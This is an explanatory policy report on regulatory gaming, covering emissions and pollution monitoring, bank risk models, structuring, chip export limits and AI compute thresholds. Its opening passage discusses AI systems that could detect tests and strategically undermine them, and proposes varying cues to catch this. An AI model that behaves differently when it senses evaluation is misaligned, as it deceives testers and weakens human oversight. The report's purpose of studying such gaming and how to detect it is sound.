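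*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) reported that in most known cases of AI systems undermining a test, people intended to mislead the tester. Some smartphones, for example, speed up when they detect a common performance test. The paper reported no known case in which deception originating with the AI made a test fail and caused significant harm, but it warned that this could change as AI systems become more strategic.

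Ferrara proposes an equivalent of the road test for AI. A tester would change one possible clue at a time, such as the format of a question or who appears to be asking it, and check whether the model's behaviour shifts. This could expose a model that responds to one of those clues, but could miss one that responds to a clue the tester didn't think of.

### Blue skies on paper

A defeat device makes an accurate instrument record misleading emissions, whereas some Chinese cities appear to have changed the figures after measuring the air. China defined a "blue sky day" as one with an air pollution index of 100 or less, and national plans set targets for the share of such days. According to *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?*, from 2003 a city needed blue skies on at least 80 per cent of days (292 in a normal year) to qualify for a national environmental award, and the government raised this to 85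 per cent (311 days) in 2007. A city short of its target could gain a day by lowering an index of 101 by one point.

*Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* found a break at 100 in the official figures of 37 large cities from 2000 to 2009. Ghanem and Zhang (2014), in *Effortless Perfection*, tested cities separately and found suspicious readings of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, in about half of them. These readings were more common on days when manipulation was harder to notice. Weather and traffic would not make days at 100 much more common than days at 101. A city could have reduced real pollution by closing factories on a bad day, but hardly precisely enough to produce a sharp break at 100.

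Even widespread manipulation may affect only a minority of days. Ghanem, Shen and Zhang (2020), in *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation in China's Air Pollution*, estimate that Beijing manipulated between 4 and 16.8 per cent of its reported blue sky days each year. If the city reported 280 such days, between 11 and 47 would be false, which could decide whether it met a yearly target.

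Jesse Turiel and Robert Kaufmann used monitors at US embassies and consulates as an independent check on local stations in five Chinese cities. They found statistically significant differences between the two, as *Air pollution data in five Chinese cities differs for local VS US* (2021) reports. Such differences justify investigation but do not prove tampering, because readings from different parts of a city can also differ without it.

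### Cleaner air on the days that count

American local governments found a way to influence the official pollution record without falsifying readings. The EPA let many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, which cost about half as much as measuring every day, and published the dates a year ahead. A county that exceeded the limits faced stricter controls on its factories and could lose federal money for roads.

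Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare pollution near monitoring sites on days when the monitors were on and days when they were off. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The gap rose above 7 per cent when the previous month's pollution had exceeded the level of the annual limit, and almost disappeared when the air had recently been clean.

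Several checks suggest that the schedule caused the gap. Zou found no gap around sites that measured pollution every day, or around monitors that followed the same schedule but tracked pollutants with no legal limit. When a site closed, its gap disappeared because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. People had been cutting pollution on those days, and there was little sign that they had moved it to other days.

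Local governments probably helped to coordinate this. They can issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy, and they were 10 per cent more likely to begin a warning on a monitored day. The schedule seems to have affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings can explain only part of the gap. Gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers. These manufacturers often have spare capacity and can shift production more easily than power stations.

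The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) describes how Texas gave a company air-quality data every five minutes in 2017. A national news organisation alleged that the company used the data to adjust its emissions and reduce what a nearby monitor detected. Oklahoma had given the same company similar access but withdrew it after a complaint. Such data is more useful to a company than knowing when a monitor is on, because the company can see how close the reading is to the limit and cut back only when necessary.

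### What changed afterwards

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in the road test. A road test is much harder for software to recognise, because the route, traffic and steering vary. But the test limits nitrogen oxides and particles, not carbon dioxide, so it does not directly close the gap in fuel use that Reynaert and Sallee studied.

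In the United States, continuous automatic monitors have replaced many part-time ones. The share of sites measuring fine particles (PM2.5) only on certain days fell from 58 per cent in 2014 to 20 per cent in 2023. Continuous monitors cost about $22,000 a year to run, compared with $41,000 for those that need a technician to collect filters.

The best evidence that continuous measurement helps is a comparison by the Inspector General. Using estimates based on satellites, weather and ground monitors for 2016 to 2020, it found significantly worse air on unmonitored days at 36 per cent of part-time sites but only 4 per cent of daily ones. If the analysis used the usual 5 per cent standard of significance, chance alone would produce this result at about 2.5 per cent of sites. The comparison is imperfect because the estimates draw partly on monitor readings, so a missing reading could itself affect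 them. The EPA said its own analyses did not support the findings, but did not share those analyses with the Inspector General.

Even a daily monitor misses days when an agency turns it off. Agencies generally have to report only 75 per cent of scheduled readings, so a daily monitor could miss 91 days a year and still meet the requirement. An agency could schedule maintenance for days when it expects bad air. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) develops a method to detect this from the timing of shutdowns. In 2022 a preliminary EPA analysis found that 79 of 1,343 fine-particle sites had a higher share of missing readings on high-pollution days. Breakdowns could explain some of these gaps, and the Inspector General found no improper use of the codes that agencies enter to explain missing data.

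Manual checks are unlikely to settle the matter. In a 2024 audit of the San Francisco Bay Area's air agency, the EPA examined about 20 readings in detail. Such an audit covers three years, during which the agency would have submitted an estimated 446,000 entries for fine particles alone. The EPA promised to build a tool by January 2026 that would compare monitors with other measurements and flag suspicious sites for staff to investigate.

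In December 2024 the EPA also committed to stop publishing the schedule for part-time monitors. This makes it harder for factories to plan around the monitors. But state and local agencies still receive the dates, and Zou's evidence on warnings suggests that some agencies were timing their actions to the schedule. As long as monitors run at fixed intervals, anyone who learns one date can work out the rest, which random inspection would prevent.

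## Learning from banking rules and risk weights

Regulatory arbitrage is the financial term for getting the same economic result in a form, place or time that is subject to a lighter rule. Banks can choose the form of a deal and the country in which they record it. American counties used timing in a similar way when they cut pollution only on monitored days.

Rules that central bankers agreed in Basel in 1988 required banks to hold capital (shareholders' money, which absorbs losses) against a promise to lend for more than a year, but not against a shorter one. An unused €100 million credit line to an ordinary company required €4 million of capital if it lasted more than a year, and none if it was shorter. Banks responded by selling 364-day lines and renewing them every year.

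### When banks grade their own loans

The 1988 rules sorted loans into a few broad classes, each with a risk weight. A bank's capital had to equal at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans multiplied by their weights. Company loans had a weight of 100 per cent, so a bank needed €8 of capital to lend a company €100, whether the company was sound or struggling. Struggling companies paid more interest, which made risky lending attractive.

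Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks calculate risk weights from their own estimates of risk. An AI developer is in a similar position when it tests its own model and decides which safeguards the result requires. A bank's main estimate is a borrower's probability of default within a year, which a formula in the rules converts into a weight. In Behn, Haselmann and Vig's *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), the median estimate for German companies is 0.38 per cent. That gives a weight of 65 per cent, which requires €5.19 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending. An estimate of 0.54 per cent would raise the requirement to €6.09.

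Supervisors examined the model behind these estimates before approving it, and a bank had to show that it had used the model for at least three years. The process was so expensive that only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the study applied, though those banks made about half of the loans.

Approval took years, and banks moved one group of loans at a time to the new system. A company might therefore have one loan under an approved model and another, from a different bank, still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the company's chance of default, but only the first bank's estimate affected its capital requirement. Behn and colleagues found that estimates for the same company in the same year were 22 to 29 per cent lower when they affected the bank's capital requirement.

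| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Awaiting approval | Under approved models |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 2.6% | 1.8% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 1.9–2.6% | 2.1–3.0% |
| Average risk weight, by the same formula | 59% | 49% |
| Average interest rate | 7.9% | 8.8% |

Banks' errors were largest for the borrowers they rated safest, where required capital rises fastest with estimated risk and so understating the risk saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest estimates, banks reported an average default risk of 0.06 per cent, but the actual rate was 0.53 per cent. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risks for the same company. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

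Estimates for existing loans barely changed when a bank moved them to the new system, so supervisors looking for sudden revisions would have missed the problem. The errors came in with new lending. By 2009, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions, such as doubts about a company's managers. The approved models were still slightly better than the unapproved ones at ranking borrowers by risk. Similarly, a safety test could rank AI models correctly and still understate how dangerous all of them are.

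Banks might also have got this result without meaning to. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a company's risk at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 per cent. The most optimistic bank can offer the cheapest loan, so it wins the business, and only its estimate appears in the records. Banks charged higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which counts against this explanation. However, Behn and colleagues had to infer those rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of the sample. The banks held too little capital under either explanation.

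In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the loan's risk to regulators. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates with the median for each loan. One bank's estimates were 25 per cent below the median on average, and another's were 69 per cent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks, especially for privately held companies, about which outsiders know less. The gap between the estimates of banks with low and high capital could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by about a third.

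Plosser and Santos found the same link within individual banks over time, so it does not arise only because more cautious banks both hold more capital and expect more defaults. Their evidence is otherwise weaker than the German evidence. They compared banks' estimates with one another, not with actual defaults, and some of the banks were still in a trial period in which the estimates did not yet determine their capital. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found that estimates varied widely among nine large US banks, but only a few banks had consistently high or low estimates.

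Plosser and Santos point out that the rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly. They suggest making the expected punishment for a false report larger than the cost of an honest one. They also warn that if supervisors compare banks with their peers, a bank may report whatever it expects the others to report. A regulator that compared AI developers' risk estimates would face the same danger. It could reduce that danger by having someone with no stake in the result assess the same model.

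### A floor under the models

Regulators' main answer is the output floor, which limits how much a bank can gain from its own models. Under the 2017 version of the Basel rules, risk-weighted assets are:

the higher of (the bank's own calculation) and (72.5% × the standard calculation)

The standard calculation uses weights from the rulebook. *Do Not Blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026) discusses an example in which a bank's own figure is 76 and the standard figure is 140. The floor is 101.5, and the bank needs capital equal to 8 per cent of that, or 8.12. It would need 6.08 under its own models and 11.2 under the standard weights. An equivalent for AI would let a developer's own assessment reduce the duties attached to a large training run, but only up to a limit.

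The floor does not require anyone to prove that a model is wrong, but once a bank is at the floor, its own estimates no longer affect how much capital it needs. The bank in the example could, without needing more capital, lend to riskier borrowers until its own figure rose by a third, from 76 to 101.5, as long as the new loans had the same standard weights. This brings back the weakness of the 1988 rules. The floor also gives banks less reason to maintain good models. Folpmers, writing for the Global Association of Risk Professionals, argues that the floor pushes banks towards the standard method.

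The EU is phasing the floor in, from 50 per cent in 2025 to 72.5 per cent in 2030, with temporary exceptions. One of them lets banks reduce the standard weight for a company without a credit rating from 100 to 65 per cent if they estimate its chance of default at no more than 0.5 per cent. This makes the floor depend on the kind of estimate it was meant to guard against, and creates a sudden drop in required capital at the 0.5 per cent cutoff. For a bank bound by the full floor, lowering an estimate from 0.51 to 0.50 per cent would reduce the capital required for a €100 million loan by about €2 million.

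Banks and some regulators want such relief to last. *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* (Walker, 2025) puts the average increase in banks' risk-weighted assets at 8 per cent by 2033. A senior French regulator argues that repairs to the models have already dealt with the inconsistencies (Alexander, 2026, *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*). Finnish and Dutch supervisors oppose the French push for relief (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*).

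The European Central Bank's review of internal models, from 2016 to 2021, led to substantial repairs. It produced more than 5,000 findings and added about €275 billion to risk-weighted assets. Arnal and Lannoo argue that large inconsistencies remained and that the floor requires little extra capital for the industry as a whole. But the main comparison of banks they describe dates from 2013, before the review began, so it cannot show how much the repairs achieved. The European Commission has promised proposals on the floor and on lending to unrated companies, according to Arthur Cox's *Commission Communication on the Competitiveness of the Banking Sector*. Langmuir (2026), in *New briefing note*, expects the wider package in early 2027.

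US regulators have proposed a simpler remedy. The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals to Modernize the Regulatory Capital Framework* (2026) describes a plan to stop the largest banks from using their own models to set capital for ordinary loans. Arnal and Lannoo note that these banks could still use their own models for trading risks.

### Staying small, or looking small for a day

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, set thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion in bank assets. A bank that ended the year with at least $10 billion became subject to a cap that roughly halved its fees on debit-card payments. At $50 billion, banks faced annual stress tests by the Federal Reserve and had to plan for their own collapse. *Differential Bank Behaviors around the Dodd-Frank Act Size Thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds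 slowed their growth.

New York Community Bancorp kept its assets close to the $50 billion threshold for several years, partly by selling loans. In 2015 it agreed to buy a rival, which would have taken it far past the threshold, but the deal collapsed. Such a merger makes sense when crossing a threshold adds fixed costs, because a bank that crosses by a wide margin can spread those costs over more business.

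In 2018, Congress raised the $50 billion asset threshold for stricter bank rules to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter rules from $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets when it failed in 2023, and the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that lighter rules had contributed to weak supervision.

A bank can also shrink its balance sheet just for the day it is measured. Many European banks reported their quarter-end borrowing, while large American banks had to report daily averages. Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in the Repo Market*, found that foreign banks withdrew about $170 billion from one American market for short-term loans at the end of each quarter, then returned. Averaging removes most of the benefit, because one day of lower borrowing barely changes a 90-day average.

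### Splitting deposits to stay under $10,000

Since the 1970s, American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. A report can draw the attention of tax inspectors or the police, so people with cash to hide began making several smaller deposits. Courts disagreed about whether this was illegal when each deposit was below the threshold. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, a practice known as structuring, even when the money is lawful.

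The Supreme Court narrowed the offence in 1994 by ruling that prosecutors had to prove a defendant knew that splitting payments was a crime. The defendant in that case, Waldemar Ratzlaf, had paid a gambling debt with cheques for less than $10,000 each, which he bought at several banks. Congress removed the knowledge requirement within months, but prosecutors still had to show that a person meant to avoid the report.

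Civil forfeiture, which allows the government to seize money without charging its owner, weakened that safeguard in practice. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) took more than $35,000 from the Dehko family, who ran a grocery shop in Michigan and often deposited slightly less than $10,000. According to the Institute for Justice, which represented them, their insurance covered cash theft only up to $10,000, so they deposited their cash before it exceeded that amount. The government dropped the case and returned the money.

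The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reported in 2017 that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten cases it sampled. By then the IRS had largely limited such seizures to money from crime, and Congress wrote the limit into law in 2019. A ban on splitting AI training runs would also have to distinguish evasion from ordinary engineering, since developers often train in stages for technical reasons.

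### The argument over a credit score of 620

The Dehkos' deposits were just below a legal cutoff because of a different cutoff at the same number. Economists have had a similar argument about American mortgages. *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) examined risky mortgages for which borrowers had provided little proof of income. About twice as many of these loans went to borrowers with credit scores just above 620, on a scale of 300 to 850, as to borrowers just below it. Loans to those just above 620 were also 10 to 25 per cent more likely to default, although a higher score should mean a safer borrower.

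Keys and colleagues blamed securitisation, in which lenders bundle loans and sell them to investors. Investors bought loans more readily if the borrower's credit score was at least 620. A lender that expected to sell a loan had less reason to check the borrower carefully, so lenders made more bad loans just above the cutoff.

*Securitization and Moral Hazard* (Bubb and Kaufman, 2014) gave a different explanation. In the 1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, advised lenders to take extra care with credit scores below 620. Lenders adopted 620 as their own cutoff and investigated applicants below it more closely. They therefore made fewer and better loans below it, whether or not they planned to sell them.

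The original data covered only loans that lenders had sold, so they could not be used to separate the two explanations. Suppose lenders make 100 loans at a score of 619 and 200 at 620, and sell 80 per cent of each. An analyst who sees only the sold loans counts 80 and 160, and might conclude that loans above the line were easier to sell. Bubb and Kaufman included unsold loans and found groups of mortgages in which lending and defaults jumped at 620 but the share sold did not. Keys, Seru and Vig had replied to an earlier version of Bubb and Kaufman's paper in 2012. They also used data on unsold loans, and reported that for risky loans with little paperwork, scores above the line did make a sale more likely or faster.

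Both sides agree that lenders checked borrowers less carefully above 620 but disagree about why. If the checks were lax because loans were easy to sell, making lenders keep a share of each loan would help. It would do much less if lenders were following an old guideline. The most useful evidence came from loans where one of the suspected causes was absent. A regulator that found AI models clustered just below 10^26 operations could similarly check developers beyond the reach of the American laws. If their models clustered there too, budgets or hardware would be a better explanation than the laws.

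## Learning from chip export limits

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has openly sold versions for China that stay below American export limits. Its motive is much clearer than the reason mortgages clustered at a credit score of 620, which economists could only infer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules, has had to decide whether to change the limits in response.

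### The A800 and the first limits

In October 2022 BIS restricted chips that reached both a processing score of 4,800 and an interconnect speed of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Interconnect speed is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. It matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

BIS now calls the processing score total processing performance (TPP):

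TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. Each step counts as two operations, which is why the formula multiplies by 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. Many chips can do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by the bit length gives the same score for either size. If a chip's scores differ by bit length, the highest counts.

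Wccftech's *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China* lists the A800's speed as 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 312 trillion multiply-and-add steps. The chip's TPP is therefore 2 × 312 × 8, or 4,992. The advertised speed doubles to 1,248 trillion operations a second with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, but the BIS (2023) definition of TPP excludes that gain.

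The A800 exceeded the processing limit by 4 per cent but escaped the rule, which covered only chips that reached both the processing and interconnect limits. Its predecessor, the A100, had an interconnect speed of exactly 600 GB/s. Nvidia cut this to 400 GB/s for the A800 and left the other main specifications virtually unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. Nvidia made the H800 from the more powerful H100 in the same way.

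Nvidia maintained that it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the A800 was below the threshold and that customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also describes these designs as legal, which makes them avoidance rather than evasion.

Observers disagreed about how much the slower connection would matter. Wccftech expected groups of A800s to fall well short of those of A100s. A year later, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) judged in *Wafer Wars* that the modified chips performed almost identically in real AI work, and reported that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of them to China. BIS also concluded that chips below its limits could be nearly as good for training. Because the rule had applied only to chips that reached both limits, Nvidia could stay below whichever one was easier to avoid.

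### Density, and a band below the line

In October 2023 BIS dropped interconnect speed, so that a TPP of 4,800 was enough to restrict a chip designed or marketed for data centres. The change caught both the A800 and the H800. But a buyer could still have combined several weaker chips, since three with a TPP of 1,600 have the same total as one with 4,800. BIS therefore added a second test:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

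A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 on a 200 mm² die has a density of 8, while an older chip with the same TPP on an 800 mm² die has a density of 2. BIS restricted data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more, so the first chip would need a license and the second would not.

CSET describes density as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. Newer manufacturing fits more computing power into each square millimetre, and the resulting chips usually use less energy, which makes training cheaper. Using density let BIS lower the TPP limit to 1,600 without restricting many obsolete chips. The density rule also restricted Nvidia's L4, which Patel and colleagues considered much weaker than the chips that even strong supporters of the controls wanted to stop.

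BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says the density test was meant "to preempt future workarounds". For the same reason, BIS required companies to notify it before sending China some chips "just below the restricted threshold". BIS then had 25 days to allow the sale or require a license, so officials could examine a redesigned chip before it left the country without banning every chip near the threshold.

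Gaming chips, like other chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, needed notice at a TPP of 4,800 or more. Below that limit they faced no requirement, whatever their density. Nvidia's RTX 4090 scored 5,286, about 10 per cent above the limit. The RTX 4090D, made for China, scored 4,707, which is 1.9 per cent below it, and its successor, the RTX 5090D, scored 4,750, which is 1 per cent below.

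### The H20 and the "cut line"

Patel and colleagues predicted that Nvidia could not get around the 2023 limits, even with an entirely new design. Within six weeks, Nvidia had designed three more chips for China. The most important was the H20, which performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second on an 814 mm² die. Its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.91.

| Limit for data-centre chips going to China | Consequence | Position of the H20 |
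|---|---|---|
| TPP of at least 4,800 | License, usually denied | 51% below |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 | License, usually denied | Above on TPP, 51% below on density |
| TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS | 1.3% below on TPP, high enough on density |
| TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to 5.92 | Notice to BIS | Above on TPP, 9% below on density |

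The H20 therefore needed neither a license nor notice under these limits. It fell 32 TPP points short of one notice requirement and avoided the other because its die was so large. With the same TPP and a die smaller than 740 mm², it would have been in the notice band. Nvidia used the same large die as in the H100 and disabled much of its computing power.

BIS had anticipated one version of this trick. It excluded silicon made with older, flat transistors from the die area, so a manufacturer could not lower a chip's performance density by adding cheap blank pieces. But it counted the whole area of a modern die, including any part the manufacturer had switched off.

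Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo responded to such redesigns at a defence conference on 2 December 2023. If a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" and the chip still let China do AI, she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day." She also asked Congress for more money, since BIS had a budget of only $200 million (Martin, 2023, *‘We cannot let China get these chips’*).

BIS acted much more slowly than that. It had taken a year to close the gap that the A800 used, and the government did not tell Nvidia that it needed a license for the H20 until April 2025. The government cited the chip's memory and interconnect speeds, which the 2023 limits did not cover. The H20 can read its memory at 4,000 GB/s, faster than the H100, and this helps it run trained models. That summer the government agreed to grant licenses after all.

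Raimondo's warning also had a drawback. If officials may restrict any chip just below the cutoff, manufacturers can no longer rely on the number when they plan products. The rule then works more like a standard, and companies lose much of the advance notice that justifies having a number.

### A line fitted to existing chips

In January 2026, BIS set a much higher line for case-by-case review of sales to China and Macau. A chip had to have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which it exchanges data with its memory) below 6,500 GB/s.

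The rule in the Federal Register (2026) names two products that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. AMD advertises the MI325X at about 2,600 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 20,800, or 1 per cent below the limit of 21,000. The H200 scores about 15,800. The government fitted this limit to chips that companies already sold, whereas Nvidia had designed the A800 and the H20 to fit earlier limits. The rule's summary says it covers the H200 "and its equivalents, as well as less advanced chips", and the rule includes no calculation showing that danger begins at 21,000.

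A number chosen this way is clear, but it gives officials no principle for refusing the next chip. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, which favours strong controls, predicts that chipmakers will use the policy to press for exports of more advanced products.

The rule makes it hard to design another chip for the Chinese market. It covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published it. It also caps the volume of each product, so that the total TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. If Americans have bought 100,000 units of a chip, China can receive up to 50,000. A chip made only for China would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero.

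Exporters must also meet several other conditions:

- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm the chips' performance.
- The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- The chips must not go to military users, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.
- The exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and list remote users from China and seven other places.

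A day after BIS issued the rule, President Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on imports of the two named chips. Because the chips have to enter the United States for testing, the government can collect the tariff before they go on to China. CNAS suggests this may be a way around the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

CNAS estimates that Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025 and that 85 per cent went to American users. The cap for the H200 is half of those 1.7 million chips, or 850,000. Adding AMD's chip raises the cap to the equivalent of about 890,000 H200s, more than twice the 390,000 that CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026. If the government approved every type of chip that the rule makes eligible, the total could reach 2.3 million.

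These are estimates of how many chips the rule would allow, not of how many China has received. They depend on uncertain sales data, and the forecast for Chinese factories is an average of two very different forecasts. Sales also need Beijing's cooperation, and in January Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents that H200s could not enter the country. But sales could also exceed the cap, because the American government can change the rule or approve larger exports.

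CNAS considers most of the safeguards almost unenforceable. A laboratory can confirm what a chip does, but not who will use it a year later. In 2024 researchers found that Huawei, which is under American sanctions, had probably used a front company to obtain nearly 3 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The promise about factory capacity is also doubtful, because the H200 is made on the same scarce production lines as Nvidia's newer chips.

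### Renting chips held abroad

A Chinese company could avoid every limit on shipments by renting chips in another country. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. CSET pointed out in 2023 that the new chip limits still allowed such rentals.

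BIS restricted remote access to advanced chips three years later, in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting or transferring these chips now needs a license if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the cutoff for "significant" as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million.

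That is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At the speed Clark assumed when estimating the cost of training runs, a customer with that many chips would need about six months to reach 10^25 operations and more than five years to reach 10^26. The cutoff therefore slows a large training run but does not limit its total compute.

BIS tried to prevent structuring by adding together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network. Otherwise, an operator could have supplied 10 million TPP from each of three sites and stayed below the line at every one. The rule should work better for training than for running finished models. Sites that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, which would normally make them linked, but separate sites can each answer users' questions with their own copy of a model.

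The rule also covers chips that a data centre bought for other customers but later used for Chinese ones. Data centres already supplying Chinese companies above the cutoff have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license to continue. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts on social media, because BIS considers them less dangerous. This might tempt operators to describe other work as recommendation.

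To make diversion harder, BIS also began requiring licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. It is too early to tell how data centre operators will respond. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to address the 12 million cutoff and how BIS adds sites together.

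### What the limits achieved despite redesign

Redesign does not by itself show that a limit failed. The better test is how much performance a company has to give up to get below the line:

| Chip for China | Original chip | Main reduction | Loss of TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | A100 | Interconnect speed, from 600 to 400 GB/s | None |
| RTX 4090D | RTX 4090 | TPP, from 5,286 to 4,707 | 11% |
| H20 | H100 | TPP, from about 15,800 to 2,368 | 85% |

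By this measure, the 2022 rule did little to limit the A800, while the 2023 rule forced Nvidia to give up much of the H20's processing power. A buyer would need almost seven H20s to match one H100 in processing power, and would have to pay for the extra space, electricity and connections. The H20 lost less performance at running finished models, because Nvidia kept its memory fast.

CNAS reports that Chinese AI companies describe the chip shortage as the main obstacle to their progress. Its figures imply that in early 2025 China had only about 14 per cent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 74 per cent in the United States. Export controls explain only part of that gap, since American companies also spent heavily on data centres. CSET expected the controls to increase pressure on Chinese companies to develop their own chips, and in 2023 Patel and colleagues already saw Huawei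 as the likely alternative.

The evidence therefore suggests that the controls made advanced computing scarcer and more expensive in China but did not cut off access to it. The scarcity also depends on the government keeping the cutoff where it is. CNAS estimates that exports up to the January cap would raise China's new supply for 2026 from the equivalent of 390,000 H200s to about 1.28 million, without Nvidia or AMD having to redesign a chip.

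## Checking whether AI developers stay under the lines

Regulators depend on AI developers to report how much computation went into a model, because no one can measure it from the finished model. Export limits on chips are easier to check, since anyone who buys an RTX 5090D can measure its speed and compare it with the limit. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on developers' reported figures in the EU, the United States or the United Kingdom. In November, civil society groups asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify them, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

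Researchers have described many ways for a developer to stay under a compute threshold, but there is much less evidence that any developer has used them for that purpose.

### Getting more from less training

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four ways a model could become more capable than its counted training compute suggests. One is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. If a rule counts only the original run, a model trained with 0.9 × 10^26 operations stays below a 10^26 threshold even after another 0.3 × 10^26 operations of fine-tuning.

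Most fine-tuning uses less than 1 per cent of the original compute and adds little general ability. To find the point at which it becomes retraining under another name, Pistillo and Villalobos use a published formula in which a model's loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. They calculate that an improvement has to reach about 2 per cent to stand out from random variation. That requires compute to grow by a factor of:

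0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

They round the increase of 14.4 per cent up to 15 per cent and treat anything larger as a source of new general abilities.

A developer can also reuse a model it already has. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar methods can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. For distillation, that estimate is partly based on comparisons of model size, such as a student 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, but a smaller model does not necessarily perform as well. In an experiment that compared performance directly, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 per cent less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

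Model expansion adds new, untrained parameters to a trained model, so the larger model starts with part of its learning done. In published experiments, this saved 20 to 76 per cent of training compute, though several used small models from before 2020.

Developers can potentially save the most training compute by using more computation when the model runs, for instance by letting it make many attempts at each problem. Using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation on each request can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute, but the developer has to pay for the extra computation on every request. If a developer handles a million requests a day at 1 cent each, using 100 times as much computation would raise its daily bill from $10,000 to $1 million. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $104 million on Clark's figures, so the extra bills would cancel the saving on training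 in about three and a half months. The method makes more sense for a small number of valuable requests, which might be all that someone trying to build a weapon needs.

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that most of these estimates come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. Developers also have ordinary reasons to use all four methods. Researchers described distillation in 2015, years before any government set a compute line, and companies use it because small models are cheaper to run. A distilled model just below 10^26 operations is therefore weak evidence that its developer wanted to avoid the law.

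### What counts towards the total

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider should generally count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities. Later training by the same company, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, so a company working alone can't stay under a compute cutoff by leaving fine-tuning out of the total.

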